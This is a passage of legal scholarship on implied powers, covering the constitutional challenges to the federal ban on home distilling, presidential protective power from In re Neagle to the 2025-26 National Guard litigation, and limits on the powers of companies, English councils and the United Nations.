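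Today the tax is generally $13.50 on a gallon of spirits at 50 percent alcohol, and a distiller owes it from the moment the spirits exist. Distillers need a permit and must register their stills. They must give the Treasury keys to the premises, let officers in at any hour and put up a sign naming the business. The law bans distilling in a house or in a shed, yard or enclosure connected with one, as well as on boats and in breweries, wineries and shops that sell liquor. Anyone who breaks these location rules can face five years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

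Scott McNutt legally distills fuel alcohol in a shed 261 feet from his house and wants to make spirits to drink. In 2014 the government sent him a letter warning that he could face prosecution for making spirits at home. He sued in Texas with three other hobbyists and the Hobby Distillers Association, which claimed more than 1,300 members. John Ream, a former aerospace engineer who owns a brewery in Ohio, sued separately because he wanted to make whiskey at home. The Fifth Circuit decided McNutt's case, and the Sixth Circuit decided Ream's.

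### Whether the ban helps to collect the tax

The two courts agreed that the power to tax could not support the ban by itself, since it forbids conduct and does not require a payment. They disagreed about whether the Necessary and Proper Clause authorizes the ban.

Jones, writing for the Fifth Circuit, held that the ban does nothing to further tax collection. She called it an "anti-revenue provision" because it imposes no tax and stops people from making spirits that the government could have taxed. If the government licensed home distillers instead, they would face the same rules and penalties as any other distiller. She added that the government can investigate evasion much better now than it could in the nineteenth century. The government might also revive the 1867 report's idea of taxing a distillery's capacity, so that distillers would gain less from hiding what they made.

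Judge Raymond Kethledge (2026), in *Ream v. U.S. Dep't of the Treasury*, accepted that the ban might directly reduce revenue, but thought Congress could also consider its indirect effects. Without the ban, many people would drink homemade spirits instead of taxed spirits from distilleries, and Congress could reasonably expect that for every home distiller who paid the tax, many others would not. The ban therefore moves drinkers from untaxed spirits to taxed ones. Kethledge also noted that Ream, who said he would gladly pay the tax, had not offered to give the Treasury keys to his house or to hang a sign outside it.

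This argument depends on two quantities, the share *p* of their output on which hobbyists would pay tax if distilling were legal, and the share *s* that the ban leads them to replace with taxed spirits from a store. Ignoring enforcement costs, the ban raises revenue if *s* is greater than *p*. If hobbyists evaded the tax as widely as the committee thought distillers did in 1867, *p* would be at most one-eighth, and the ban would raise revenue once hobbyists bought more than one bottle for every eight they gave up making. If most hobbyists paid the tax, the ban would probably lose money. Neither judge cited modern figures for either share.

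There is some reason to think *p* would be fairly high among the people the ban affects. Someone willing to evade the tax is probably willing to ignore the ban too, so the ban mainly stops people who obey the law. Prosecutors can also charge evaders with possessing an unregistered still, which carries the same penalty as distilling at home. Judge Andre Mathis, who dissented from Kethledge's opinion because he thought Ream had no right to sue yet, described a 2016 federal indictment over a moonshine still. Prosecutors charged the defendants with having an unregistered still, producing spirits unlawfully and failing to post a bond, but did not charge them under the home ban. The most recent conviction under the ban that Ream could find was more than fifty years old.

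These facts suggest that the government could manage without the ban, which would have decided the matter under Jefferson's test. They matter much less under Marshall's test, and Kethledge quoted Marshall's warning against judges measuring how necessary a law is. The ban also has a clear purpose, since a still is easier to hide in a house than in a building devoted to distilling, and officers cannot easily search houses at night. During the debate on the original restrictions, Representative James Garfield of Ohio, the future president, made the same point about breweries, where people had hidden small stills among the machinery.

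The Department of Justice argues that Jones should have considered the distillers who comply, rather than the people who give up distilling because they cannot do it at home. Distillers who comply work in places that officers can inspect, which makes the tax easier to collect. By her reasoning, the department says, Congress could not even require distillers to register, because some people would rather stop distilling than register.

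This is a strong reply to the claim that a law cannot help collect a tax if it reduces the taxed activity. It is less convincing about what hobbyists can actually do. A hobbyist can register a still, but few can afford separate premises to make a few bottles of bourbon. The law also lets the Treasury approve distilling on another business's premises if the revenue would be safe, but it makes no such exception for homes. Even so, the Sixth Circuit seems to have the better argument on fit. Jones showed that Congress could protect the tax with a milder law, but courts since *McCulloch* have not required Congress to choose the mildest one.

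### The lamp oil precedent

In *United States v. Dewitt* (1869), the Supreme Court considered a federal ban on selling mixtures of naphtha and lamp oil. The government argued that the ban supported its tax on other lamp oils, because people who could not buy the mixture would buy those instead. The Court found this effect "too remote and too uncertain". It treated the ban as a police regulation, which only the states could enact.

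Jones relied on this decision as an example of Congress banning one product to help it tax another. The government had cited later cases in which courts upheld rules for taxed goods, including *Felsenheld v. United States* (1902), where the Supreme Court let Congress forbid tobacco companies to put coupons in their packages. Jones thought these cases did not apply because they concerned goods that the government was taxing, while the ban keeps homemade spirits from existing. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian research group, had also urged the court to reject the comparison with *Felsenheld*.

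The comparison with *Dewitt* has a serious weakness, because the naphtha mixture carried no tax, while whiskey is taxed wherever someone makes it. As the Department of Justice points out, the *Dewitt* opinion distinguished the existing laws on distilling, which it called "plainly adapted to secure the collection of the tax imposed". The home ban was already in force when the Court wrote this. The remark doesn't settle the question, since the Court didn't need it to decide a case about lamp oil and didn't mention home stills, but it makes *Dewitt* better support for the government than for McNutt.

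Kethledge did not cite *Dewitt*, but his claim that people will buy taxed spirits if they cannot make their own resembles the argument the Court rejected there in 1869, that people would buy taxed oil if they could not get the mixture. He relied on a sentence in *Felsenheld*, which allows Congress any rule for making taxed goods that is "not in itself unreasonable". The government's inspection argument avoids the difficulty with *Dewitt* because it concerns collecting the tax on spirits people make, not increasing sales of a substitute.

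### What else Congress could ban

Jones's second ground was that the ban is not proper, even if it is necessary. If Congress may forbid an activity at home because someone might hide taxable income or goods there, she asked, "what cannot be banned?" She suggested that this reasoning would let Congress outlaw home businesses and remote work. In their brief, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the plaintiffs add home cooking and in-home childcare. Ream gave the Sixth Circuit a similar example, in which Congress puts a tiny tax on bread and then forbids people to bake their own.

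Kethledge answered that whether a law is plainly adapted to its end is a question of fact, so the facts limit how far the decision extends. Americans have evaded liquor taxes since the Revolution, and Congress investigated the problem before it passed the 1868 law, but nobody has comparable evidence about bread. He thought alcohol was unique in this respect, or nearly so, and that calling such an old law unconstitutional from the beginning would "border on rationalist conceit". The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* also argues that Congress restricted where people could distill only after it had tried for years to collect the tax and failed.

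This would keep Congress from banning home baking now, but it is less convincing as a permanent limit, because people have evaded tax on more than liquor. Many people who clean houses or look after children for cash do not report all their income. On the government's reasoning, a long enough record of such evasion might support a ban on doing that work at home. The limit also depends on how closely judges check the record. Kethledge required "facts, not speculation", which is close to the standard Kennedy wanted in *Comstock*, but he accepted facts from the 1860s and left it to Ream to show that anything had changed.

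Whether the ban uses an independent power depends on how one describes that power. A general power to decide what people may make at home would be too large to be incidental to collecting taxes. A power to decide where people may make a heavily taxed product is much smaller, and resembles the permit and key rules that nobody in these cases has challenged. In *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Federal Law Banning Home Alcohol Distilleries*, Somin uses the broader description and concludes that the ban is improper even if it is necessary. Roberts's question from 2012 suggests the opposite conclusion. The insurance mandate applied to people who wanted to stay out of the market, while McNutt and Ream want to make a product that Congress has taxed, with interruptions, since 1791.

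The pretext argument does not help the hobbyists much. Jones used the word, but she did not find that Congress had another purpose. In 1884 the Supreme Court said the distilling rules as a whole had "one purpose only", to secure payment of the tax. The rule on homes also appears beside rules on boats and breweries, places that have little in common except that a still is easy to hide there. The child labor tax, by contrast, made sense only as a way to stop child labor.

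### The question before the Supreme Court

The Fifth Circuit refused to rehear McNutt's case in June 2026, and the government asked the Supreme Court to review it in August. The Court granted review on October 19. On November 25 it gave McNutt and the other hobbyists until January 13, 2027, to file their main brief, according to its docket, *Department of Justice, et al., Petitioner v. Scott McNutt, et al* (2026), so the case was still undecided in early December.

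The question the Court accepted concerns only the taxing power. Ream had filed a petition in July, mostly about the commerce power, in which he asked the justices to overrule or clarify *Raich*. The State of Ohio (2026) and fourteen other states supported him. The government asked the Court to take McNutt's case and leave Ream's waiting, partly because McNutt had received a warning letter and Ream had not. It also said it no longer relied on the commerce power in either case.

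Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Necessary and Proper Clause Case on Federal Law*, expects the most important ruling on the Necessary and Proper Clause since 2012, perhaps with a fuller account of what makes a power "great" and "independent". But the justices could decide the case without giving that account. If they agree with Jones that the ban does not help collect the tax, they need not decide whether it is proper. To uphold the ban, they would have to reject her objection that it is improper, but they could do so by citing the long history of liquor tax evasion, without defining an independent power.

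Federal control of home distilling might survive even if the government loses. A trial judge in Texas ruled that the ban also exceeds the commerce power, but the government did not appeal that part of the decision, and neither appeals court considered it. Somin, who wants the Court to strike down the ban, concedes that it might be valid under *Raich*.

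## Powers implied from a duty to protect

The ban on home stills protects tax revenue by keeping distillers out of places where they could easily evade the tax, whether or not any of them would. Arguments for protective powers often rest on possible harm in this way. A government that has to keep something safe can always find another danger and another measure that might reduce it, whereas a duty to deliver a letter ends when the letter arrives.

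Hamilton made the best-known argument for leaving protective powers unlimited in *Federalist 23* (December 1787). He listed what the common defence requires: raising armies, building fleets, making rules for both, directing them and paying for them. He argued that these powers should exist "without limitation" because nobody can foresee the dangers a nation will meet or the means it will need. Since the dangers are infinite, he wrote, "no constitutional shackles can wisely be imposed" on the power that deals with them.

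Hamilton claimed less than these phrases suggest. He was defending powers that the Constitution would list, and he applied his argument to whatever is essential to forming, directing and supporting the armed forces. The drafters still imposed some limits, such as barring Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time. But his reasoning does not depend on armies, so anyone responsible for keeping something safe could use it. It also has a gap, because even if nobody can list the right means in advance, someone may still be able to judge them afterwards. Much of the later law concerns who that should be.

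### Repelling, preventing and removing causes

A duty to protect can mean a duty to repel attacks, to prevent them, or to remove the conditions that make them likely. The examples below show how much further each reading goes than the one before.

| Reading | Guarding a judge | Defending a country |
|---|---|---|
| Repel an attack | Stop a man who is hitting him | Fight an invading army |
| Prevent an attack | Escort him, or arrest someone who has threatened him | Fortify the border, or detain suspected saboteurs |
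| Remove the conditions that make attacks likely | Close newspapers that stir up anger at his rulings | Control industry, schools and political parties |

A power to repel attacks applies only during an attack, which other people can usually see. Preventing attacks requires predicting them, and removing their causes requires a theory of why people become dangerous. Poverty, schooling and political opinion might all contribute, so a government that read its duty to protect as including the removal of causes would have something close to a police power. A similar chain of reasoning, which also involved schools, failed in *Lopez*.

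Protective duties also differ from others in what is at stake. Suppose a precaution imposes a burden *c* and lowers the chance of some disaster by *p*, and the disaster would do harm *H*. The precaution is worthwhile if *pH* is greater than *c*. Few precautions meet that test when the harm is a stolen letter, but almost all do when it is the loss of the country, even if *p* is tiny. This calculation shows only that a measure is prudent, not that the government has a right to take it. Hamilton had drawn that distinction in the bank dispute, but it is hard to maintain when people are frightened. A protector also learns little from experience, because nothing may happen whether a precaution worked or was useless.

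### A justice's bodyguard

In 1888 Stephen Field, a Supreme Court justice hearing cases in California, ruled against Sarah Terry in a dispute over her claim to have married a rich former senator. She and her husband David, once the state's chief justice, fought with officers in the courtroom, went to jail for contempt and threatened Field's life. When Field returned the next summer, the U.S. attorney general had a federal marshal assign him a bodyguard, David Neagle. On August 14, 1889, in a railway dining room, David Terry came up behind Field and struck him. Neagle thought Terry was reaching for a knife and shot him dead, but Terry was unarmed.

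California charged Neagle with murder. A federal court could free him only if he had acted "in pursuance of a law of the United States", and no statute expressly provided bodyguards for judges. According to Oxford University Press' *In re Neagle*, his case therefore depended on the attorney general's own authority to order the protection. In *Cunningham v. Neagle* (1890), usually called *In re Neagle*, the Supreme Court voted six to two to free him, with Field taking no part.

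Justice Samuel Miller read the president's constitutional duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed" as including "all the protection implied by the nature of the government under the Constitution", as well as enforcement of the express terms of statutes and treaties. He reasoned that judges cannot carry out federal law if litigants may kill them for their rulings, so the executive has to protect a judge when there is good reason to expect an attack. He rejected California's argument that only the states could keep the peace, because he thought the national government could use force anywhere in the country to carry out its own functions.

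He also had a narrower ground, a statute that gave federal marshals the same powers in each state as its sheriffs had. A California sheriff could have defended Field. Justice Lucius Lamar, dissenting, did not object to protecting judges but thought the Necessary and Proper Clause left Congress to provide for their protection. In his view, a man who claims he had legal authority to kill has to show that he had it.

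The inference was easy on these facts, because the executive was protecting one named man against people who had threatened him, and Neagle fired when an assault was already under way. The International Court of Justice similarly inferred in 1949 that the United Nations had a power to protect its staff. But Miller's phrase about protection implied by "the nature of the government" is much broader than was needed to free Neagle.

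### From a man's life to the movement of trains

In the summer of 1894, members of the American Railway Union refused to handle trains carrying Pullman sleeping cars, in support of strikers at the Pullman company. Traffic around Chicago largely stopped. The attorney general obtained an injunction forbidding interference with the mail and interstate trains. President Grover Cleveland also sent troops, over the protests of the governor of Illinois. The union's president, Eugene Debs, disobeyed the injunction and went to jail for six months.

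The trial court had based the order on the Sherman Act, but the Supreme Court relied on broader grounds. In *In re Debs* (1895), Justice David Brewer wrote for a unanimous Court that the government could use "the entire strength of the nation" to secure the powers and rights that the Constitution placed in its care. He reasoned that if the government could clear the tracks with soldiers, it could also take the milder step of asking a judge for an order.

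This went well past *Neagle*, because the executive was now protecting the flow of mail and trade against people who had stopped work or encouraged others to stop. The injunction even forbade the union's leaders to persuade railway workers to quit, so it restricted speech even where no one had attacked a train. Four months earlier, the same Court had refused to let the government break up the sugar monopoly.

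Brewer limited this power by barring the government from using such suits to interfere in purely private quarrels, and he stressed that Congress had already taken charge of the mail and interstate railroads. The executive also had to convince a judge to issue an injunction, whereas Cleveland did not have to convince one to send troops. Still, the decision gave employers and officials a powerful tool against strikes. In 1932, Congress sharply restricted injunctions in labor disputes.

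### Monaghan's protective power

Henry Monaghan, a law professor at Columbia, defended a limited version of this authority in a 1993 article, *The Protective Power of the Presidency*. He argued that the president may protect the federal government's personnel, property and instrumentalities from harm without waiting for a statute. He offered this as a narrower alternative to the claim that a president may do whatever the nation needs. He held that the president may not violate a statute, even in an emergency, so Congress can restrict the power. He also held that the power does not include a general authority to override private rights for the public good.

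Government lawyers had been relying on a similar idea for some time. William Rehnquist wrote the leading executive branch opinion in 1971, when he headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Antiwar protesters planned to block traffic in Washington to keep federal employees from getting to work, and Rehnquist concluded that the president could use troops to stop them. Later, as chief justice, he objected to long chains of reasoning in *Lopez*.

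Recent disputes have depended on a slightly different definition from Monaghan's. Goldsmith (2025), in *Thoughts on the Interim Order in Trump v. Illinois*, describes an "inherent or independent" power to protect "federal personnel, property, and functions". The word "functions" is what allows the power to grow. An attack on a judge or a building is fairly easy to identify, but a strike, a traffic jam or a noisy crowd may interfere with a function. A president who could remove every obstacle to the work of federal agencies would hold much of the general authority to keep order that states have.

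Lawyers now also call the power inherent, which makes it harder for courts to test. In *Neagle*, Miller inferred the authority partly from the duty to execute the laws, so a court could ask how closely a measure served that duty. Goldsmith, who headed Rehnquist's old office from 2003 to 2004, thinks the protective power has a long history in practice but an uncertain basis in the Constitution and the Supreme Court's decisions.

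### The steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, which would have closed the mills that supplied steel for weapons. President Harry Truman ordered his secretary of commerce to seize most of the nation's steel mills and keep them running. A government lawyer told the trial judge that only elections and impeachment limited the president's power in such an emergency. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither Congress nor the Constitution gave Truman authority for the seizure.

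Justice Jackson, who had upheld Filburn's penalty ten years earlier, wrote a separate opinion that has influenced later courts more than the majority's. He sorted presidential acts by their relation to what Congress has done:

1. When Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
2. When Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it, the president has only his own powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the answer may depend more on events than on legal theory.
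3. When the act conflicts with what Congress wants, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". He can prevail only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson put the seizure in the third category because Congress had provided other ways to deal with strikes and had considered and rejected seizure in 1947. He also distrusted any power that grows with danger, because he suspected that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies".

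Chief Justice Fred Vinson cited both *Neagle* and *Debs* in his dissent. He argued that Truman was keeping Congress's defence programs going until Congress could decide what to do, and Truman had reported the seizure to Congress at once. The older cases do support a president who acts first to protect what Congress has set up. But *Neagle* differs because Congress had not already refused to provide bodyguards for judges, as it had refused to authorize seizures like Truman's.

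Under Jackson's scheme, the size of the danger matters less in the third category, because a president usually cannot override a decision by Congress even with an alarming forecast. The scheme does much less to limit claims based on such forecasts in the second category. *Neagle* belongs in the second category unless the statute on marshals counts as authorization. Most unforeseen dangers also belong there, because Congress is unlikely to have legislated about something nobody expected.

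### A danger that Parliament declared

Jackson's categories restrain a president but not a legislature that uses danger to enlarge its own powers. Australia's highest court had faced that problem a year earlier. Australia's constitution lists the federal Parliament's powers, including naval and military defence. In 1950 Parliament relied mainly on the defence power to dissolve the Communist Party and take its property.

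The Communist Party Dissolution Act opened with nine recitals, or statements of fact and purpose, which described the party as working toward violent revolution and using sabotage and espionage. The act also allowed the government to declare other organizations unlawful and individuals dangerous to defence. A person declared dangerous could not hold a federal job or lead certain unions. He could try to prove in court that he was not a communist but could not contest the finding that he was dangerous.

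In *Australian Communist Party v Commonwealth* (1951), six of seven judges held the act invalid. Justice Wilfred Fullagar wrote that "a stream cannot rise higher than its source". He explained that a power to make laws about lighthouses did not let Parliament regulate something else just because it believed the thing was a lighthouse. Likewise, Parliament could dissolve the party only if doing so had a real connection with defence, and the act's recitals showed only that Parliament believed it did.

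The judges accepted that defence covers more than fighting off attackers. During the First World War the same court had let the government fix the price of bread. Fullagar distinguished measures that always belong to defence, such as enlisting soldiers, from measures like price control, which need a grave enough emergency to support them. Australian troops were fighting in Korea in 1951, but the majority did not think the country faced an emergency that could support this act. The Australian defence power therefore grows in war and shrinks in peace. Hamilton had objected to this kind of variation in Jefferson's test, but without it a court would have to forbid price control even in wartime or allow it permanently.

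Chief Justice John Latham, the lone dissenter, thought that Parliament and the government should decide whether the country was in danger. He had a point, since judges seldom see intelligence reports and do not have to answer for it if the country's defence fails. But the majority did not need to weigh secret evidence. The law penalised people because of what the government believed about them, without requiring proof of sabotage or sedition that a court could examine. The majority left Parliament free to punish such acts. The government then asked voters to amend the constitution, and they narrowly rejected the proposal in September 1951.

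### National Guard deployments since 2025

American courts have recently considered how far a president can use soldiers to protect federal officers. Each state's governor normally commands its National Guard, a part-time military force. A federal statute, Section 12406, lets the president take control of the Guard if there is an invasion or rebellion, if there is a danger of either, or if the president cannot "execute the laws" with "the regular forces".

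In June 2025, after protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, President Donald Trump used this statute to call up 4,000 members of the California Guard for 60 days. According to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the West Coast, he invoked no other statute, and the troops' job was to protect federal personnel and property. Fortune (2025) reported that no president had deployed a state's Guard without its governor's permission since 1965. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, sued, and on June 12 Judge Charles Breyer blocked the order. A week later the Ninth Circuit let the deployment continue, holding that courts must give the president's decision "highly deferential" review (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ninth Circuit*, 2025).

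Breyer then held a trial on what the troops had done. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 forbids the military to execute the laws unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The troops' training materials listed crowd control and traffic control among the forbidden activities, but commanders had told them that a constitutional exception covered these tasks when they were protecting federal personnel or property. In September 2025, Breyer rejected the exception and found that the government had broken the law. A protective assignment can widen in practice. Here, soldiers who had to keep immigration officers safe ended up closing streets and holding back crowds, which is largely police work.

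The government appealed, and in January 2026 the Ninth Circuit put that appeal on hold until it decided related cases. In one of them, *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2025), two of three Ninth Circuit judges had let the president call up 200 Guard members to protect an immigration building in Portland.

A third deployment, in Chicago, reached the Supreme Court. On October 4, 2025, Trump called up 300 members of the Illinois Guard to protect federal personnel and property, and members of the Texas Guard followed. Lower courts barred the deployment, and on December 23 the Court refused to lift that bar in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025).

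The majority first concluded that "regular forces" probably means the regular military. The president would therefore have to show that he could not execute the laws with the military, which suggested that Section 12406 applies only where the military may lawfully execute them. The government named no statute that allowed the military to do so in Illinois and relied instead on an inherent power to protect federal personnel and property. But it also maintained, as the executive branch long had, that such protection does not count as executing the laws under the Posse Comitatus Act. The Court replied that, if so, it was hard to see how protection could count as executing the laws under Section 12406.

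This part of Section 12406 does not let the president call up the Guard to protect a building unless doing so counts as law enforcement. But if it does count, the 1878 act forbids the army to do it without express permission. The government therefore needed law enforcement to have a broad meaning under Section 12406 and a narrow one under the 1878 act. The Court did not decide whether the protective power exists. It held only that the government had not shown, at this early stage, that the power justified calling up the Guard under Section 12406.

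In *Trump v. Illinois*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but worried about the majority's reasoning. He gave the example of a mob about to storm the federal courthouse in Philadelphia while the army was too far away to help. Under the majority's reading, the president presumably could not use this part of the statute to send the Guard. The decision left in place the long-asserted power to protect federal property with regular troops, so Kavanaugh thought it might lead presidents to use the army more. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, objected that the Court had never explained why the president's inherent authority was not enough. Alito also found it surprising that Guard members might be able to arrest immigrants but not protect the officers making arrests.

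Kavanaugh's example is difficult because the attack is about to happen, which fits the first reading of protection. If soldiers are otherwise free to help, a rule against using the Guard makes little sense there. Los Angeles was a weaker case for the power because the assignment lasted for weeks and covered operations that had not yet met resistance.

The president soon announced that he was withdrawing the Guard. On December 31, 2025, the Ninth Circuit cleared the way for Newsom to regain control of California's troops. According to Moore (2026), in *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat*, the Justice Department later tried to drop its appeal of the original order, but the court refused. On October 23, 2026, a divided panel ruled for California. Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment* reports that the judges found a violation of the separation of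 powers.

The panel also rejected the claim of a rebellion in Los Angeles, holding that it was not even "a colorable assessment" within a "range of honest judgment" (quoted in California Governor's Office, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal*). In *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, Somin (2026) welcomed the ruling because it gives the president only limited deference. Limited deference is closer to the Australian judges' position than the Ninth Circuit's June 2025 order was, but the Supreme Court has not adopted it. The majority in *Trump v. Illinois* declined to say whether courts may review a president's findings under the statute, and Alito cited an 1827 decision suggesting that courts must accept those findings.

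A legal challenge to the National Guard deployment in Washington, D.C., is also unresolved. An appeals court heard arguments on October 14, 2026, more than a year after the patrols began, according to Scripps News' *Appeals court presses Trump administration on legality of DC National Guard deployment* (2026). The president already commands the District's own Guard, so he did not need Section 12406 to call it up.

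A future president could avoid much of this dispute by invoking the Insurrection Act, which lets him use the Guard or the army against obstruction of federal law and some kinds of domestic violence. Goldsmith considers the act a stronger basis than the protective power because it contains Congress's express authorization to use troops to enforce the law. That authorization would put the president in Jackson's first category if the facts met the act's conditions. How far judges should defer to him on those facts is still disputed. Braver (2026), in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History*, argues that judges cannot answer that question without studying how Congress wrote and revised the act.

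## Companies, federations and international bodies with listed powers

American federal power might have grown as it did because of the unusual Necessary and Proper Clause, or because of the judges who interpreted it. Both explanations can be checked against companies, international organizations and several other federations, which also hold listed powers, mostly without such a clause and always under different courts.

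### Companies and their objects

Under the Companies Act of 1862, people in Britain could form a company by registering a memorandum that stated the company's purposes, which lawyers call its objects. The Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company registered objects that included making railway carriages and acting as mechanical engineers and "general contractors". It then bought a concession to build a railway in Belgium, hired a man named Riche to build it, and later backed out. When Riche sued, the company argued that it never had the power to make the contract.

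Justice Colin Blackburn, in the court below, thought a corporation could make any contract unless Parliament had taken that power away, and he saw no sign that it had. In *Ashbury Railway Carriage v. Riche* (1875), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, presumed the opposite. Lord Cairns called the memorandum "as it were, the charter", in a passage reprinted in the manual *Secretarial practice*, and held that it limited what the company itself could do, as well as its directors. The contract was therefore void, and even a unanimous shareholder vote could not make it valid. The Lords read "general contractors" in the memorandum as referring to contracts connected with engineering, because the words could otherwise have covered any business.

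Blackburn's view did fit corporations that the Crown created by royal charter, which could generally do whatever an ordinary person could do with property and contracts. A company formed under an act of Parliament could not, because it was "a simple statutory creature", in the words of a judge quoted in *Secretarial practice*. The distinction resembles the American one between inherent and delegated powers.

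The strict rule lasted five years in its original form. In *Attorney General v. Great Eastern Railway* (1880), the Lords allowed a railway to supply rolling stock to another line. Lord Selborne, who had also sat in Riche's case, said that courts should apply the rule reasonably and permit whatever was fairly "incidental to, or consequential upon" the things Parliament had authorized, unless Parliament had prohibited it. No statute required this addition. He reached something close to the Necessary and Proper Clause because a railway company cannot operate if it needs express permission for every act.

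Some useful activities still failed the "incidental" test. In *Attorney General v Mersey Railway Co* (1907), a railway ran buses from its station into the town. The buses connected with the trains, but they also carried people who were not taking the train, for any distance. The Lords held that a general bus service was not incidental to running a railway. The company would have had a better case under Marshall's test, since buses plainly bring passengers to trains.

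Companies got around the rule by writing longer lists. The Essequibo Rubber and Tobacco Estates, registered in 1910, had many objects and a final clause telling courts to treat each one as independent of the others. The company underwrote an issue of shares in a Cuban oil business, and in *Cotman v. Brougham* (1918) the Lords reluctantly held that it had the power to do so. Lord Wrenbury complained that drafters now used the memorandum "to bury beneath a mass of words the real object" of a company.

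By 1966 the Court of Appeal had accepted a clause that allowed a company to carry on any business its directors thought they could usefully combine with its main one. The directors could therefore set the extent of their own powers by their opinion, which the Australian judges had refused to let Parliament do in the Communist Party Case. The cases differ because the company's founders had agreed to the clause, and investors could read it before they bought shares.

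Courts still did not accept borrowing as a purpose in itself. Introductions Ltd, formed to serve foreign visitors to the 1951 Festival of Britain, later turned to breeding pigs and borrowed from a bank to do it. Its memorandum listed borrowing as an independent object, but the Court of Appeal held that borrowing is always for some further purpose, and pig breeding was not one of the company's purposes. The company was treating a means as an end, which was also Madison's objection to the Bank of the United States. Because the lender knew what the loan was for, it could not enforce its security.

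As the last case shows, the rule usually hurt outsiders who dealt with the company. A shareholder could ask a court to stop an act outside the company's objects before it happened, but once a deal went wrong, the company or its liquidator could use the rule to escape a debt. In UK Parliament's *HL Deb 21 February 1989 vol 504 cc508-21* (1989), Lord Strathclyde, the minister who proposed abolishing most of the rule, said that it gave "little or no protection" to anyone and that innocent outsiders were the chief losers. Careful drafting could avoid the rule, so it mostly affected companies whose objects were poorly drafted.

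Parliament had weakened the rule in the 1970s and largely ended it in 1989. Under section 31 of the *Companies Act 2006*, a company's objects are now unrestricted unless its own rules restrict them. Under section 39, nobody can challenge the validity of a company's act by arguing that its constitution did not allow it. Limits still matter inside the company, because directors have a duty to obey its constitution and shareholders can sue to restrain them. Charity law still requires charities to restrict their objects, according to the official notes to the Act.

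### A list that the borrower could not rewrite

Companies escaped their limits partly because they wrote their own lists of powers, whereas Parliament wrote the lists for English local councils. Section 111 of the Local Government Act 1972 let councils do anything that facilitated their functions or was "conducive or incidental" to them. On paper, this was as generous as Marshall's reading of the Necessary and Proper Clause in the US Constitution.

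Between 1983 and 1989, the London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham made hundreds of bets on interest rates through contracts called swaps. In a simple swap, two parties choose a nominal sum, and one pays a fixed rate on it while the other pays the market rate. Neither lends the sum itself. If the council received 10 percent on £10 million and paid the market rate, it gained £200,000 a year when that rate was 8 percent and lost £300,000 when it was 13 percent. Interest rates rose and the council began to lose heavily. The government's district auditor asked the courts to declare the contracts void.

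The banks admitted that most of the swaps were unlawful but argued that some of the later ones might have helped the council manage its debts, which stood at £390 million in March 1989. The Court of Appeal agreed that some swaps could be incidental to borrowing. In *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council and Others* (1991), Lord Templeman replied in the House of Lords that a council "is not a sovereign body" and may do only what Parliament expressly or impliedly authorizes. Parliament had regulated council borrowing in detail, and he would not add swap trading to that scheme. He held that a power does not become incidental merely because it is convenient, desirable or profitable, whereas Marshall had defined "necessary" partly as "convenient".

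The limit voided similar contracts that councils across the country had made, and the banks spent much of the 1990s suing to get their money back. The auditor who enforced it had no stake in the deals, since an auditor's job was to look for unlawful spending. But outsiders again bore the losses, and lenders became wary of dealing with councils. A 1997 act protected certain council contracts from this kind of challenge, and the Localism Act of 2011 gave English councils power to do anything that individuals generally may do. Parliament thus moved councils much closer to the position Blackburn had claimed for companies.

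### The United Nations and its agencies

The United Nations Charter lists the organization's purposes and the powers of its main bodies, but it has no general clause on implied powers. In September 1948, a militant Jewish group murdered Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine, in Jerusalem. The Charter did not specify whether the UN could claim compensation from a government responsible for such a death, so the General Assembly put the question to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main judicial body.

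In its 1949 *Reparation* opinion, the International Court of Justice held that the UN has those unlisted powers that arise "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". All fifteen judges agreed that the UN could claim for its own losses, and eleven agreed that it could also claim for harm to an agent injured in its service. The majority reasoned that the UN must send agents on dangerous missions, and that they will work well only if someone will protect them. An agent who relied on his own country for protection might feel obliged to serve its interests, and a small or hostile government might do nothing for him. The majority concluded that the UN needed the power to bring the claim itself.

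Judge Green Hackworth, an American, dissented on this second kind of claim. He accepted implied powers only when they were tied to powers the Charter expressly grants, while the majority had inferred this one from the organization's duties in general. He also denied that the power was essential, because a victim's own state could bring a claim and the UN could compensate its staff or their families from its own funds. He seems to have been right about the meaning of "essential". The majority chose a strict word but accepted a power that was merely very useful, as an American court might have done under a looser word. Its inference was at least short, from sending someone into danger to seeking payment when he is killed. Israel paid the UN compensation for Bernadotte's death in 1950.

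The Court soon read the word more loosely as well. In the 1950s and early 1960s, the UN sent peacekeepers to Egypt and the Congo, though the Charter never mentions peacekeeping. France and the Soviet Union refused to pay their shares. In *Certain Expenses* (1962), the Court advised by nine votes to five that the costs were valid expenses of the organization. It said that if UN action "was appropriate for the fulfilment of one of the stated purposes", the presumption is that the UN stayed within its powers. That presumption covers a wide range of actions, because one of the stated purposes is to maintain international peace.

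The refusal to pay limited the organization more than the Court did. The Court's advisory opinions do not bind states, and states cannot request them. France and the Soviet Union still refused to pay. Under the Charter they stood to lose their votes in the Assembly, which avoided the confrontation by holding almost no votes in its 1964 session. The United States stopped trying to enforce the penalty in 1965. Peacekeeping continued, but the organization had to consider what its largest members would fund.

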